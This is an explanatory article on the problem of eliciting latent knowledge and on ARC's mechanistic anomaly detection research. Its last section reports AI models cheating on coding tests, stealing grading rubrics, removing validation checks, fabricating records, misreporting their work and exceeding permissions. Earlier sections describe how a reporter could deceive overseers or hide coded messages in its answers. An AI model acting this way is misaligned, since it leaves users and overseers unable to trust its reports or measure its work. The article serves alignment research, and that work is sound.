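If both reporters have the same loss, training favours the one with the smaller penalty. A penalty on complexity may stop favouring the direct translator as the predictor grows. The direct translator can be simpler because it may only need to look something up, whereas the human simulator has to contain a model of how a person reasons. But the size of the human simulator depends only on the human, while the direct translator may grow with the predictor. For a large enough predictor with strange enough concepts,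 the direct translator becomes the more complex of the two. A penalty on computing time faces a similar problem, though Christiano and colleagues think it more promising, since the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and gave 24 more proposals honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win by surviving every counterexample ARC had published so far. ARC therefore needed a new assumption to show how a winning proposal could fail, and it found one for each of the main families of proposals.

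The most popular family of proposals rewarded the reporter for being useful to a second AI. The human simulator gives the same answers whenever the video is the same, so its answers carry little information about what is happening off camera, while the direct translator's carry more. Developers could train the second AI to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter when the guesses are good.

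The reporter could earn this reward by sending coded messages. It might hide information in its choice of words, which developers could prevent by allowing only "yes" and "no". They could also require its answers to be consistent with one another. But the video always leaves some questions open, such as what is happening in a room that no camera covers. With ten independent yes-or-no questions of this kind, the reporter can send any of 1,024 messages through its answers, and each set of answers looks possible to a person. Whether anyone has tampered with the camera may itself be one of the open questions. The reporter's answer to it would then be part of the code, and the overseer could not use it to learn whether the camera had been tampered with. ARC concedes that efficient codes of this kind may not always exist.

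Another prize-winning idea uses the series of robberies in which the screen goes up faster each time. The direct translator reports a theft in both the ninth and tenth robberies, but the human simulator reports a theft in the ninth and a safe diamond in the tenth, although hardly anything has changed between them. Developers could penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state barely changes.

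This works only if small changes in the predictor's internal state correspond to small changes in the world, and they may not. If the predictor stores information as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a tiny change to its state that can reverse a fact about the diamond. The direct translator should then change its answer abruptly, and the penalty counts that change against it. Developers could try to train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, but the world is not always smooth. For example, a slightly harder push can send a ball somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

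Several entrants proposed limiting how many of the predictor's activations the reporter may read. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The human simulator needs the activations that describe the video, but the direct translator may need only the few that describe the diamond.

A reporter that chooses which activations to read as it goes may determine what a person will believe before it determines what is true. Christiano and colleagues describe a thief who first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and will take the real one only if he can do so unnoticed. Once he has tampered with the camera, the owners will believe the diamond is safe whether or not he steals it. The reporter would have to read further to determine whether he does, so it can read fewer activations by answering "safe" at once. Developers could instead fix in advance which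 activations the reporter may read for each question. But a predictor might store its facts in a list whose order depends on what it detected first, and then the facts about the diamond would have no fixed location.

A fourth proposal tests whether the reporter's answers fit together as causes and effects. Developers make the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that turns the reporter's answer from "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone". They run the rest of the predictor's computation from the altered state, ask the reporter more questions, and have people judge whether the new answers make sense. If the diamond is gone, for example, a scale under the pedestal should show less weight.

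ARC's counterexample is a reporter that monitors one small part of the predictor's state as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. When someone has altered the signal, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of a hypothetical situation, such as "the diamond is gone", and answers as a person would about that situation. Altering the signal is the smallest way to change the answer, so the developers' method will alter the signal, and all the follow-up answers will look sensible.

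This last reporter is contrived, and ordinary training seems unlikely to arrive at it by accident. ARC argues that training with this penalty would reward such a trick, so a sufficiently strong search for a low loss could find it if direct translation raised the loss enough. None of the counterexamples includes an estimate of how likely this is. In the 2021 report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case is possible.

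### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the tie between the two reporters as a theorem. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two additional kinds of node: decision nodes, which represent the AI's choices, and utility nodes, which represent the reward it gets in training.

In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather. Whether the sun is shining, *Y*, affects measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The AI receives the measurements and a question, and its answer is the decision *D*. The developers have the same measurements but cannot see the sun, so the reward cannot depend directly on *Y*.

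An answer is honest, by their definition, if it is the AI's own best guess. Write *P*<sub>A</sub> for the probabilities in the AI's model of the world and *o* for what it observes. The answer *y* is honest if

$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \geq P_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible answer } \hat{y}$$

If the AI's model gives sunshine a 70% chance, "sunny" is the honest answer, but it isn't truthful if the day turns out to be cloudy. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for an AI that is capable enough and has enough information. Under those conditions, developers can encourage honesty by rewarding true answers, at least on questions they can check.

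The developers choose a training strategy, made up of a reward based on things they can observe, a way of collecting data and a learning algorithm. They can train only in some situations, and others may arise later, such as reports from a hotter country or from a station with a jammed wind gauge. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable on a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each one.

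Finally, an evaluator looks at the evidence available to it and gives a verdict *E* on the true value of *Y*. The AI gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, such as taking every warm day for a sunny one. On a warm day when the other measurements indicate cloud, the AI's best guess about the weather is "cloudy", but its best guess about the verdict is "sunny", and only "sunny" earns the reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable agent is then dishonest, because it reports the evaluator's verdict. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator, which extends the term "human simulator" to evaluators that need not be people. The proof applies to agents that earn the highest possible reward, but real training usually stops short of that, so a few mistakes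 in a large dataset might have no effect.

Their main theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof compares two goals that an agent might have learned:

$$U = 1 \text{ if } D \text{ is the most probable value of } Y, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

$$\tilde{U} = 1 \text{ if } D = E, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

In every training situation, the verdict *E* agrees with the most probable value of *Y*, so the same answers are best for both goals, and an agent that pursues *Ũ* in every situation gets a perfect score. In some situation outside training, the evaluator would be wrong, and this agent would repeat the wrong verdict. If the training strategy could equally well output any agent with a perfect score, it may output this one.

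The same thing could happen to an AI that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. The labels may all be correct, because the examples are simple enough for the engineer to judge. The AI could have learned either to detect faulty code or to predict what the engineer would say. The developers couldn't tell which from its training record. They would need to test it on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

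### How far the theorem reaches

Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training strategy that gives feedback only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. Their theorem applies to the baseline training for the SmartVault's reporter, because that training rewards only the reporter's answers, even though the reporter reads the predictor's internal state. The theorem does not cover strategies that also reward or penalise how the reporter arrives at its answers. Most of the penalties in the ELK contest are of this kind, and the case against them rests on ARC's counterexamples. ARC has since looked for a way to use the predictor's internal workings without a reporter, by checking whether a good forecast has the usual cause (mechanistic anomaly detection).

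The theorem also assumes that the strategy is indifferent, meaning that, for all the developers know, it might output any of the agents with a perfect score. The proof depends mostly on this assumption. Every learning algorithm favours some solutions over others, and if developers knew that theirs favoured honest agents, their strategy would not be indifferent, even if all their feedback was about behaviour. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This makes the developers' task easier, so it is striking that they still cannot be certain of getting an honest agent. But if the AI already has a variable for sunshine, reading off its value is a simple way to answer, and real training might well favour it. The indifference assumption therefore seems least plausible when the AI and the developers share the same variables, as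 the theorem assumes they do.

The theorem shows that training may produce the evaluation simulator, but it gives no probability, so it would hold whether this happened once in a million runs or nearly every time. An overseer who would accept a high chance of honesty still has options. If Christiano and colleagues had to act with little preparation, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as suspect if even one reported tampering. A single report would be enough because a reporter that fails will probably give the answer a person would have given, and a person would have seen nothing wrong.

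If each reporter had an independent 30% chance of being honest, a group of ten would contain at least one honest reporter about 97% of the time, but the chances are unlikely to be independent. If the human simulator is much simpler than the direct translator, all ten reporters may turn out to be human simulators. The method also stops working if developers train the reporters to raise alarms or to disagree for the sake of variety, because an alarm would then mean little.

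### Would real training find the human simulator?

A worst-case counterexample shows only that training could produce the human simulator in some possible world. ARC itself writes that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

Training may work better than the counterexamples suggest. Many of them need a predictor whose concepts are so alien that translating them is harder than simulating a person. Models that learn from human writing probably pick up many human concepts, so the direct translator might be short and easy to find. Gradient descent also strengthens whatever computation is already producing good answers, rather than comparing finished reporters and selecting the one with the lowest loss. If a reporter starts to use the predictor's representation of the diamond early in training, a few wrong labels may not be enough to make it stop.

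One prize-winning proposal tried to use this by having developers train a series of gradually stronger predictors and adapt the reporter a little for each one. For a simple predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer, and each later step might be too small to make switching to simulation worthwhile. The Alignment Research Center answers that a stronger predictor may acquire a new way of predicting alongside the old one. The reporter then has to learn to translate the new method from scratch, and simulating a human may be easier for that part. Similarly, a predictor that greatly exceeds human ability could rely less on human concepts if they stop being the most efficient ones.

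Experiments give some support to both sides. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels became more accurate than this teacher. The strong model avoided some of the teacher's mistakes but not all of them, whereas a pure simulator of the teacher would have repeated them all. Harris and colleagues suggest that training tends to find simple patterns, so a model may ignore scattered errors but learn a systematic one, such as a teacher's preference for answers that agree with her.

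The researchers' own method is to tell the model how reliable the evaluator is. In one experiment, a small language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. It earned a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and a reward of *s* for accepting one, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5. A label in each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers gave the model a label it had never seen, describing an evaluator who was not suggestible at all.

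Without the labels, the trained model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers, about the same as before training. With them, it accepted 21.6% on average across nine training runs, and its overall accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. In six of those runs the model learned to follow the label, but in the other three it kept agreeing with the user.

The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea during the contest. Some entrants suggested training a model on judgements from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, each judgement tagged with its evaluator. The model would then be asked for the answer of an evaluator better than any in the series. ARC worried that the model would learn how the training data was produced, and behave badly when given a tag that this process could never have produced. Harris and colleagues' model handled such a tag in six of nine runs.

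But their task was much easier than the SmartVault's. Whenever *s* was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it, so the training directly rewarded honesty in some cases where the user was wrong. If no available evaluator can detect the tampering, there are no such cases to learn from. The researchers also knew the sums, so they could see which three runs had failed. An overseer who asks whether a plan has fooled all her sensors cannot check the answer this way.

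## Can the AI's internal workings show why a forecast looks good?

Developers struggle to train an honest reporter because they cannot reward true answers to questions they cannot check. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022), Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, a test that needs no reporter. Whenever the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond, something in its calculations produces that forecast. The overseer could check whether the cause is the same as in cases where she knows that nobody tampered with anything, and reject the plan if it is not.

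Language models already produce the same output for different internal reasons. In one of Christiano's examples, a model writes a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The model may have written the wrong answer because it lacks the information to give the right one, or because it predicted that the character wouldn't know.

### The usual reason for a diamond

Developers start by collecting trusted cases, in which the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. The predicted pictures in these cases follow a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond that is consistent across camera angles and stays the same from one moment to the next.

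The developers then look for an explanation, π, of how the predictor's weights (the numbers set by training) produce this pattern. A simple predictor might contain a basic notion of objects that stay where they are. A more detailed one might model light bouncing off atoms, whose arrangement is stable because small disturbances are too weak to change it. The explanation has to describe the predictor's computation. Saying that it shows a stable diamond because developers trained it to match what cameras record isn't enough, since that explanation applies equally when it correctly predicts a doctored picture.

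Finally, they take a new plan whose forecast shows a diamond and test whether π accounts for it. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames of video. The picture now stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and built something that looks like it, rather than because light is bouncing off the same stable atoms. Christiano argues that even a copy with every atom in the right place would fail the test. Atoms normally stay in place because nothing disturbs them much, but here someone designed an enormous disturbance to leave no trace.

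The developers need only cases that they know are clean. They don't have to label an example of this trick or even think of it in advance, which is the main advantage over training a reporter.

In the abstract version, a function *f* takes a situation and plan *x* and returns a number, such as the predicted chance that the camera will show a diamond. On the trusted set *D*, this number varies around an average. For a new plan *x*\*, the developers want to split the difference from that average into two parts:

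$$f(x^{*}) - \mathbb{E}_{D}[f] = \text{(part due to the usual reasons)} + \text{(part due to new reasons)}$$

Suppose *f* averages 0.70 on the trusted set, where thieves sometimes succeed, and the new plan scores 0.99, which is 0.29 higher. If a locked door accounts for 0.28 of that difference, and locked doors also explain high scores in the trusted set, there is little to worry about. If the usual reasons account for only 0.02, the other 0.27 comes from something that played no part in the trusted cases.

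This method flags unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual inputs. A bizarre plan can therefore pass if the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason, so an overseer could still use some plans that she does not understand. A plan that looks routine can fail if the diamond appears for an unusual reason.

### Several reasons at once

A real predictor would have many reasons for showing a diamond, and some tampering might slip into the trusted set. Christiano suggests a cautious rule to deal with both problems. Suppose the camera shows a diamond in 10,000 trusted cases, and the explanation divides them like this:

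| Why the diamond appears | Trusted cases | A new plan that relies on this |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 7,800 | Passes |
| A locked door stops the thief | 2,192 | Passes |
| The camera shows a recording | 5 | Fails |
| The thief trips and gives up | 3 | Fails |

The developers can separate the four reasons, but they don't know which of them are tampering. They are confident only that tampering accounts for at most a small share ε of the cases, say 0.1%, or ten cases. If reason *k* accounts for a share *p<sub>k</sub>*, then a set of reasons *S* might be the complete list of honest ones whenever

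$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \geq (1 - \varepsilon) \sum_{k} p_k$$

The rule approves a new plan only if every such set accounts for its diamond. A set that left out the locked door would miss 2,192 cases, far more than ten, so every set includes the door. A set can leave out the recording, the clumsy thief or both, so the rule rejects any plan that relies on either.

The rule is unfair to the clumsy thief, but this does little harm because the planner can choose another plan. The rule also requires an explanation that can be divided into distinct reasons. If any collection of cases could count as a reason, some collection would always leave out the new plan, and no plan would pass.

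### New defences that look like tampering

False alarms are more serious when the planner has to do something new. If no thief came in any of the trusted cases, a defence against a thief is a new reason for the diamond to appear on camera. The test may then flag the defence as it would a doctored picture. Developers can add robberies to the trusted set, but they can't include defences that nobody has tried, and people want a capable planner partly because it finds those.

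Christiano's possible repair uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted cases, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond. They still agree for that reason after a new defence, however strange. If a robber doctors both sensors, they agree because he made two false readings match. The test should therefore check why the readings agree.

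To do this, the developers start with an explanation of why the readings agree in the trusted cases. They extend it just enough to explain each reading separately in the new case, then check whether it also explains the agreement. With an honest defence, they have to add that the defence kept the diamond safe, and the known links from the diamond to both sensors then explain why the readings agree. With tampering, they can add that the robber changed the camera and that he changed the plate without adding anything that connects the two changes, so the agreement remains unexplained and the plan fails the check.

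Christiano mostly set this idea aside until ARC knew more about what its explanations would look like. It is so far only a sketch of a solution to the false alarms, because whether it works depends on those details.

### What an explanation would be

ARC does not have an adequate definition of "explanation". It is looking for heuristic explanations, which estimate what a computation will do from how it works and can be revised when someone notices something they omit. It does not require proofs, because nobody expects to prove that a large network will treat objects as permanent.

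Mathematicians use such arguments for twin primes, which are pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If *n* and *n* + 2 were prime independently of each other, roughly one number in 200 would begin a pair. They aren't quite independent, because primes above 2 are all odd, which makes *n* + 2 likelier to be prime when *n* is. With or without a correction for this, adding up the same kind of estimate over ever larger numbers gives an expected total that grows without limit. This isn't a proof, but it is a reason to expect infinitely many pairs.

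The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation of this kind that is not much longer than the statement, an idea it calls the no-coincidence principle. A neural network is also a mathematical object, so ARC hopes a computer could build an explanation of a network while training it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) says the explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use it, and the overseer would see only the algorithm's result.

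Most researchers who study the internals of neural networks want something that people can read. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata, of the startup Goodfire, now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in an early language model have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such readings can guarantee a complete picture, because a harmless-looking neuron might be part of a harmful plan when it fires together with another. An incomplete picture is a serious problem for an overseer who is looking for a kind of tampering nobody has imagined.

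Developers can also look for unusual internal activity without trying to explain that activity. But in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found no detector that worked across all the models and tasks they tested.

### Two causes that may be impossible to tell apart

Even a perfect definition of "explanation" might not be enough, because there may be no practical way to compute which of two quite different causes produced a particular result. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this worry with tests for prime numbers.

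The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime by raising a smaller number *a*, called the base, to the power *n* and dividing the result by *n*. The number passes if the remainder is *a*. With base 2, 7 passes because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. With the same base, 9 fails because 2⁹ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9. Every prime passes for every base, and nearly all other numbers fail for some base.

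The number 561 passes for every base, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. If *p* is a prime that doesn't divide *a*, then *a*<sup>*p*−1</sup> leaves 1 when divided by *p*. So *a*<sup>560</sup> also leaves 1 if *p* − 1 divides 560. For the primes 3, 11 and 17, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560:

$$560 = 2 \times 280 = 10 \times 56 = 16 \times 35$$

This means that *a*<sup>561</sup> and *a* leave the same remainder on division by 3, 11 and 17, and therefore by 561. (If one of these primes divides *a*, both remainders are zero.) The number 561 passes the test because of a coincidence among its factors, whereas a prime passes because it has no smaller factors that could make it fail. Numbers like 561 are called Carmichael numbers.

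| Primality | SmartVault |
|---|---|
| The number passes the Fermat test | The forecast shows a diamond |
| The number is prime | The diamond is really there |
| It is a Carmichael number | Someone has tampered with the camera |
| A stronger test exposes it | A check of the predictor's workings exposes the tampering |

Carmichael numbers are so rare that someone testing random numbers might never find one. But a search with an extra requirement can find one, just as the SmartVault's planner can find a rare tampering plan. Suppose a planner searches for a multiple of 3 between 4 and 1,000 that passes the test for every base. No prime in that range is a multiple of 3, and the only number that qualifies is 561, a Carmichael number.

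A stronger test, the Rabin–Miller test, exposes 561. With base 2, 2<sup>560</sup> leaves 1, as it would for a prime. The test then halves the exponent. The square of 2<sup>280</sup> is 2<sup>560</sup>, so 2<sup>280</sup> leaves a square root of 1, which for a prime could only be 1 or *n* − 1. It leaves 1, so the test halves the exponent again, and 2<sup>140</sup> leaves 67. But

$$67^2 = 4{,}489 = 8 \times 561 + 1$$

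so 67 is another square root of 1, and 561 cannot be prime. The reason is that 67² − 1 = 66 × 68. A prime that divides this product would have to divide 66 or 68. Instead, 3 and 11 divide 66, and 17 divides 68.

Efficient computation can therefore distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers. But people had the Fermat test for many years before they had an efficient test that Carmichael numbers don't pass, and there is no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into a stronger one automatically. Christiano worries that training might similarly find a predictor that forecasts pictures of diamonds without finding a way to tell real diamonds from fake ones. A reporter for such a predictor could not learn to say honestly whether the diamond was there, whatever the developers rewarded, and people who examined the predictor's internals would have the same difficulty.

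Christiano hoped that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. He guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He knew of no counterexample, which would be a function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method can tell apart. But the claim is sweeping, since it covers all computations, and it is hard to find counterexamples to a claim that nobody has stated precisely.

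This guess does not imply an 80% chance that overseers will be unable to detect tampering. Overseers need to distinguish real from faked results only in the predictors they use, and the conjecture could fail because of a contrived function that no training process would ever produce. Such a function would still matter to ARC, which wants a method that works in the worst case.

In case the conjecture is false, Christiano suggests fallbacks such as hardening the sensors so that nobody can fool them by accident. The primality example does not easily apply to a planner that has to tamper deliberately, which is a small reason for hope.

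Another fallback is based on the idea that it would be strange for an AI to seize control of every camera without in any sense knowing that it had. Developers might define "knowing" precisely and build a method that catches any tampering the AI knows about. They would then have to check that the AI understands its situation well enough for the method to apply, perhaps by monitoring how hard the AI finds it to answer questions about what is happening. Christiano calls this approach more of a vague catch-all than hardening the sensors is.

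### Estimating rare behaviour from the weights

ARC has since concentrated on the more concrete question of whether an explanation of a network can predict its behaviour with less computation than running it. Such predictions would be most useful for rare disasters. If a network does something catastrophic on one input in 10<sup>18</sup>, developers would need roughly 10<sup>18</sup> random samples to estimate how often it happens.

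An explanation could make this much easier. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and the structure of the network shows that they are independent. If each holds once in a million inputs, the chance of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

and the developers can estimate it with about three million samples. They never have to see a catastrophe.

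ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that explanations can always do at least as well as sampling. More exactly, for every network architecture *M* there is an estimator *G* that works from the structure of the network, and for all weights θ there is an explanation π, at most proportional in length to θ, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\right)^2\right] \leq \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\right]$$

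for every error tolerance ε. Here *c* is a randomly chosen question about the network and *x* is a random input. The right-hand side is the average squared error that 1/ε² random samples would give, and the estimator may take only about as long as those samples would. The random question is there to stop a cheat. If the estimator only ever had to produce one number, the explanation could simply contain that number.

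The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not formally defined. Suppose the explanation suggests that a network's average output is zero, but the estimator tries 100 of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible inputs and gets 1 every time. An estimator that relied on sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator should estimate 100/2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is almost zero, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs to the rest.

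This way of estimating an average suits an overseer who suspects that the AI behaved well in tests to reassure her, though it seems perverse. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says roughly that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles what one has seen.

The best results so far are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers simple networks in which each layer feeds the next. Its method describes the distribution of activations in each layer by their averages, how pairs of units vary together, and further terms for departures from a bell curve. It then calculates the same description for the next layer, without running any inputs through the network.

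For the same amount of computation, the squared error of Wu and colleagues' method was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Given enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695, while the method's error stayed below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that.

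But a random network has learned nothing, so it contains no concept of a diamond to find. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem. AIcrowd, a platform that ran a public contest with ARC in 2026 to improve such methods, calls trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offers very small trained networks as test cases, with 8 to 1,408 weights each. When it was published in January 2026, the largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. A predictor good enough for the SmartVault might have billions or trillions.

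### The dispute over ARC's programme

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left doubting that its full plan could succeed. One of his main objections, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), is that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appeared together in its training data. If ARC accepts that as a brute fact, it needs a principle for not also accepting "the model behaves well when we ask it to" as one. An explanation that assumed good behaviour would not help detect deception.

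Another objection is that the search for explanations could run out of time. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. An algorithm seeking the best explanation might then spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory instead of examining the model's dangerous plans. In 2025, ARC hoped to use a measure of quality that would direct the search to the important questions, but Matolcsi saw no good plan for building one.

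His most damaging objection for the SmartVault concerns explanations that refer to goals. People explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that competent employees are trying to put it there, and few could trace how it arrived. An explanation of why the camera shows a diamond may also need to refer to a goal. But "a competent AI is trying to make the camera show a diamond" explains the image equally well whether the AI protected the diamond or doctored the picture.

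ARC's answers have changed since then. In 2025, one of its researchers conceded in the discussion of Matolcsi's post that no realistic application could avoid the problem of brute facts. In a 2026 reply in the same discussion, ARC took the bolder position that explanations should cover everything in a purely computational system. For example, ARC should be able to predict from a chess program and the rules how much less often the program wins after losing its queen. ARC accepts brute facts only about data from outside the system. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact of that kind, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would not accept it as a brute fact.

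The 2026 reply also drops the plan to direct effort towards particular questions. Instead, the explanation would describe all the structure that the network has learned, and the estimator would use extra computing time on any unstructured detail. The reply also includes a concession about goals. If an AI builds another AI to do its work, both the overseer and the first AI will be uncertain about how the new one will behave, and ARC offers no guarantee.

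These answers seem to deal with the brute facts better than with the goals. A firm line between computation and data makes failure easier to recognise, because ARC can no longer call whatever it fails to explain a brute fact. It also makes the task much larger, as the reply acknowledges. The concession about delegation leaves a gap, because a plan that nobody can understand may well involve building other agents or hiring people.

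Winer also notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals more than the program's inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network this way, studying its weights would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. An overseer who received a finished predictor from somebody else, without a record of its training, might be unable to check it.

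### What happened to the diamond

By mid-2026, mechanistic anomaly detection had become an optional part of ARC's plan. Winer, who does not speak for the whole organisation, wrote that nobody had turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He could not say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but the idea was "mostly on the back burner" while they tried to understand why models perform well.

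In August 2026, Christiano returned to ARC as executive director. The plan he described in *Returning to ARC* (2026) is to explain a network's behaviour in training, use the explanation to predict what it will do in new situations, and train it against those predictions. He considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding one for a network is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

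Christiano still expects explanations to help with the original problem, because they would let developers refer to the causes of what cameras show as well as to the pictures. ARC has spent little time on this recently because he thinks finding explanations at all will probably be harder. In the discussion of the post, he described the presence of a diamond as whatever property causes certain regularities in what people observe, and said his account of how to make this work was far from complete.

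The current plan could help an overseer in a more limited way. She could use an estimator to get the probability that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong. Christiano expects that probability to jump when a model starts trying to take over, although the estimator would never output "the model is trying to take over". For the SmartVault, she would estimate the probability that an inspector who opened the case would find a fake.

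This fails if the plan would also deceive the inspector. Christiano suggests asking instead what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated thoroughly at the most revealing moment. He thinks reliable answers to questions like this would give him most of what he wants, and getting them would mean solving the core difficulties of alignment. The approach would still not be "bulletproof", because some tampering might survive any investigation. An overseer could then rule out tampering only by knowing what caused the picture.

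## Do AI systems tamper with measurements, and can it be detected?

AI systems already tamper with measurements, mostly when they write software. Developers usually check an agent's code with tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected answer. The agent can pass by writing correct code, but it may also be able to edit the tests, look up the answers, or write code that works only on the cases in the tests. Researchers call these shortcuts reward hacking. Only some of them are the sensor tampering that the SmartVault's owners worry about.

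### What real models have done

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried several wordings of the instructions for a task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that the AI cheated in 80% of attempts with the original wording, and in 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat." When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it cheated in 95% of attempts. The rate was at least 70% with every wording.

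Models also seem to cheat more on harder tasks. According to Rogero, some models that behave well on standard tasks cheat on harder versions. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more involved cheating. On an early version of one programming benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts, often through elaborate attempts to steal the grading rubric. This fits the example with 10,000 plans, where the planner turned to tampering once honest protection became less reliable than faking.

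METR (2026) later found that cheating could ruin a measurement. In tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the task length at which Sol would fail half the time as about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

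OpenAI looks for tampering with auditor agents, which are AI systems that keep changing a task and its surroundings until a model misbehaves. The auditors have found models that removed validation checks because the checks blocked their progress, and others that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI doesn't report how often this happened, and a rate would be hard to interpret because the auditors search for failures.

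Models can also give inaccurate or incomplete accounts of their own work. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model did not always accurately disclose what it had and had not done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Its released successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work, according to OpenAI's safety document, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

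Models have improved on some tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI then built a test with hard or impossible tasks to see whether a model would exceed its permissions. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that, without the safeguards in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

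It is unclear how reassuring the zero is. METR wrote when it tested Sol that a steep fall in visible misbehaviour could make it more worried, because models might have learned to evade detection. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, though not always better. In one study, OpenAI found that models that often reason about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

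### How close this is to the SmartVault

The fabricated records match the diamond example most closely, because the lost data correspond to the stolen diamond, the invented records correspond to a glass copy, and the user finds records where she expects them. Removing a validation check is more like disconnecting an alarm. Sol got a real score by extracting the answers, without falsifying a reading, but the score no longer measured whether it could do the task. A model that leaves out an obstacle resembles a reporter that gives a reassuring answer about a plan that went wrong, although the model has not touched any sensor.

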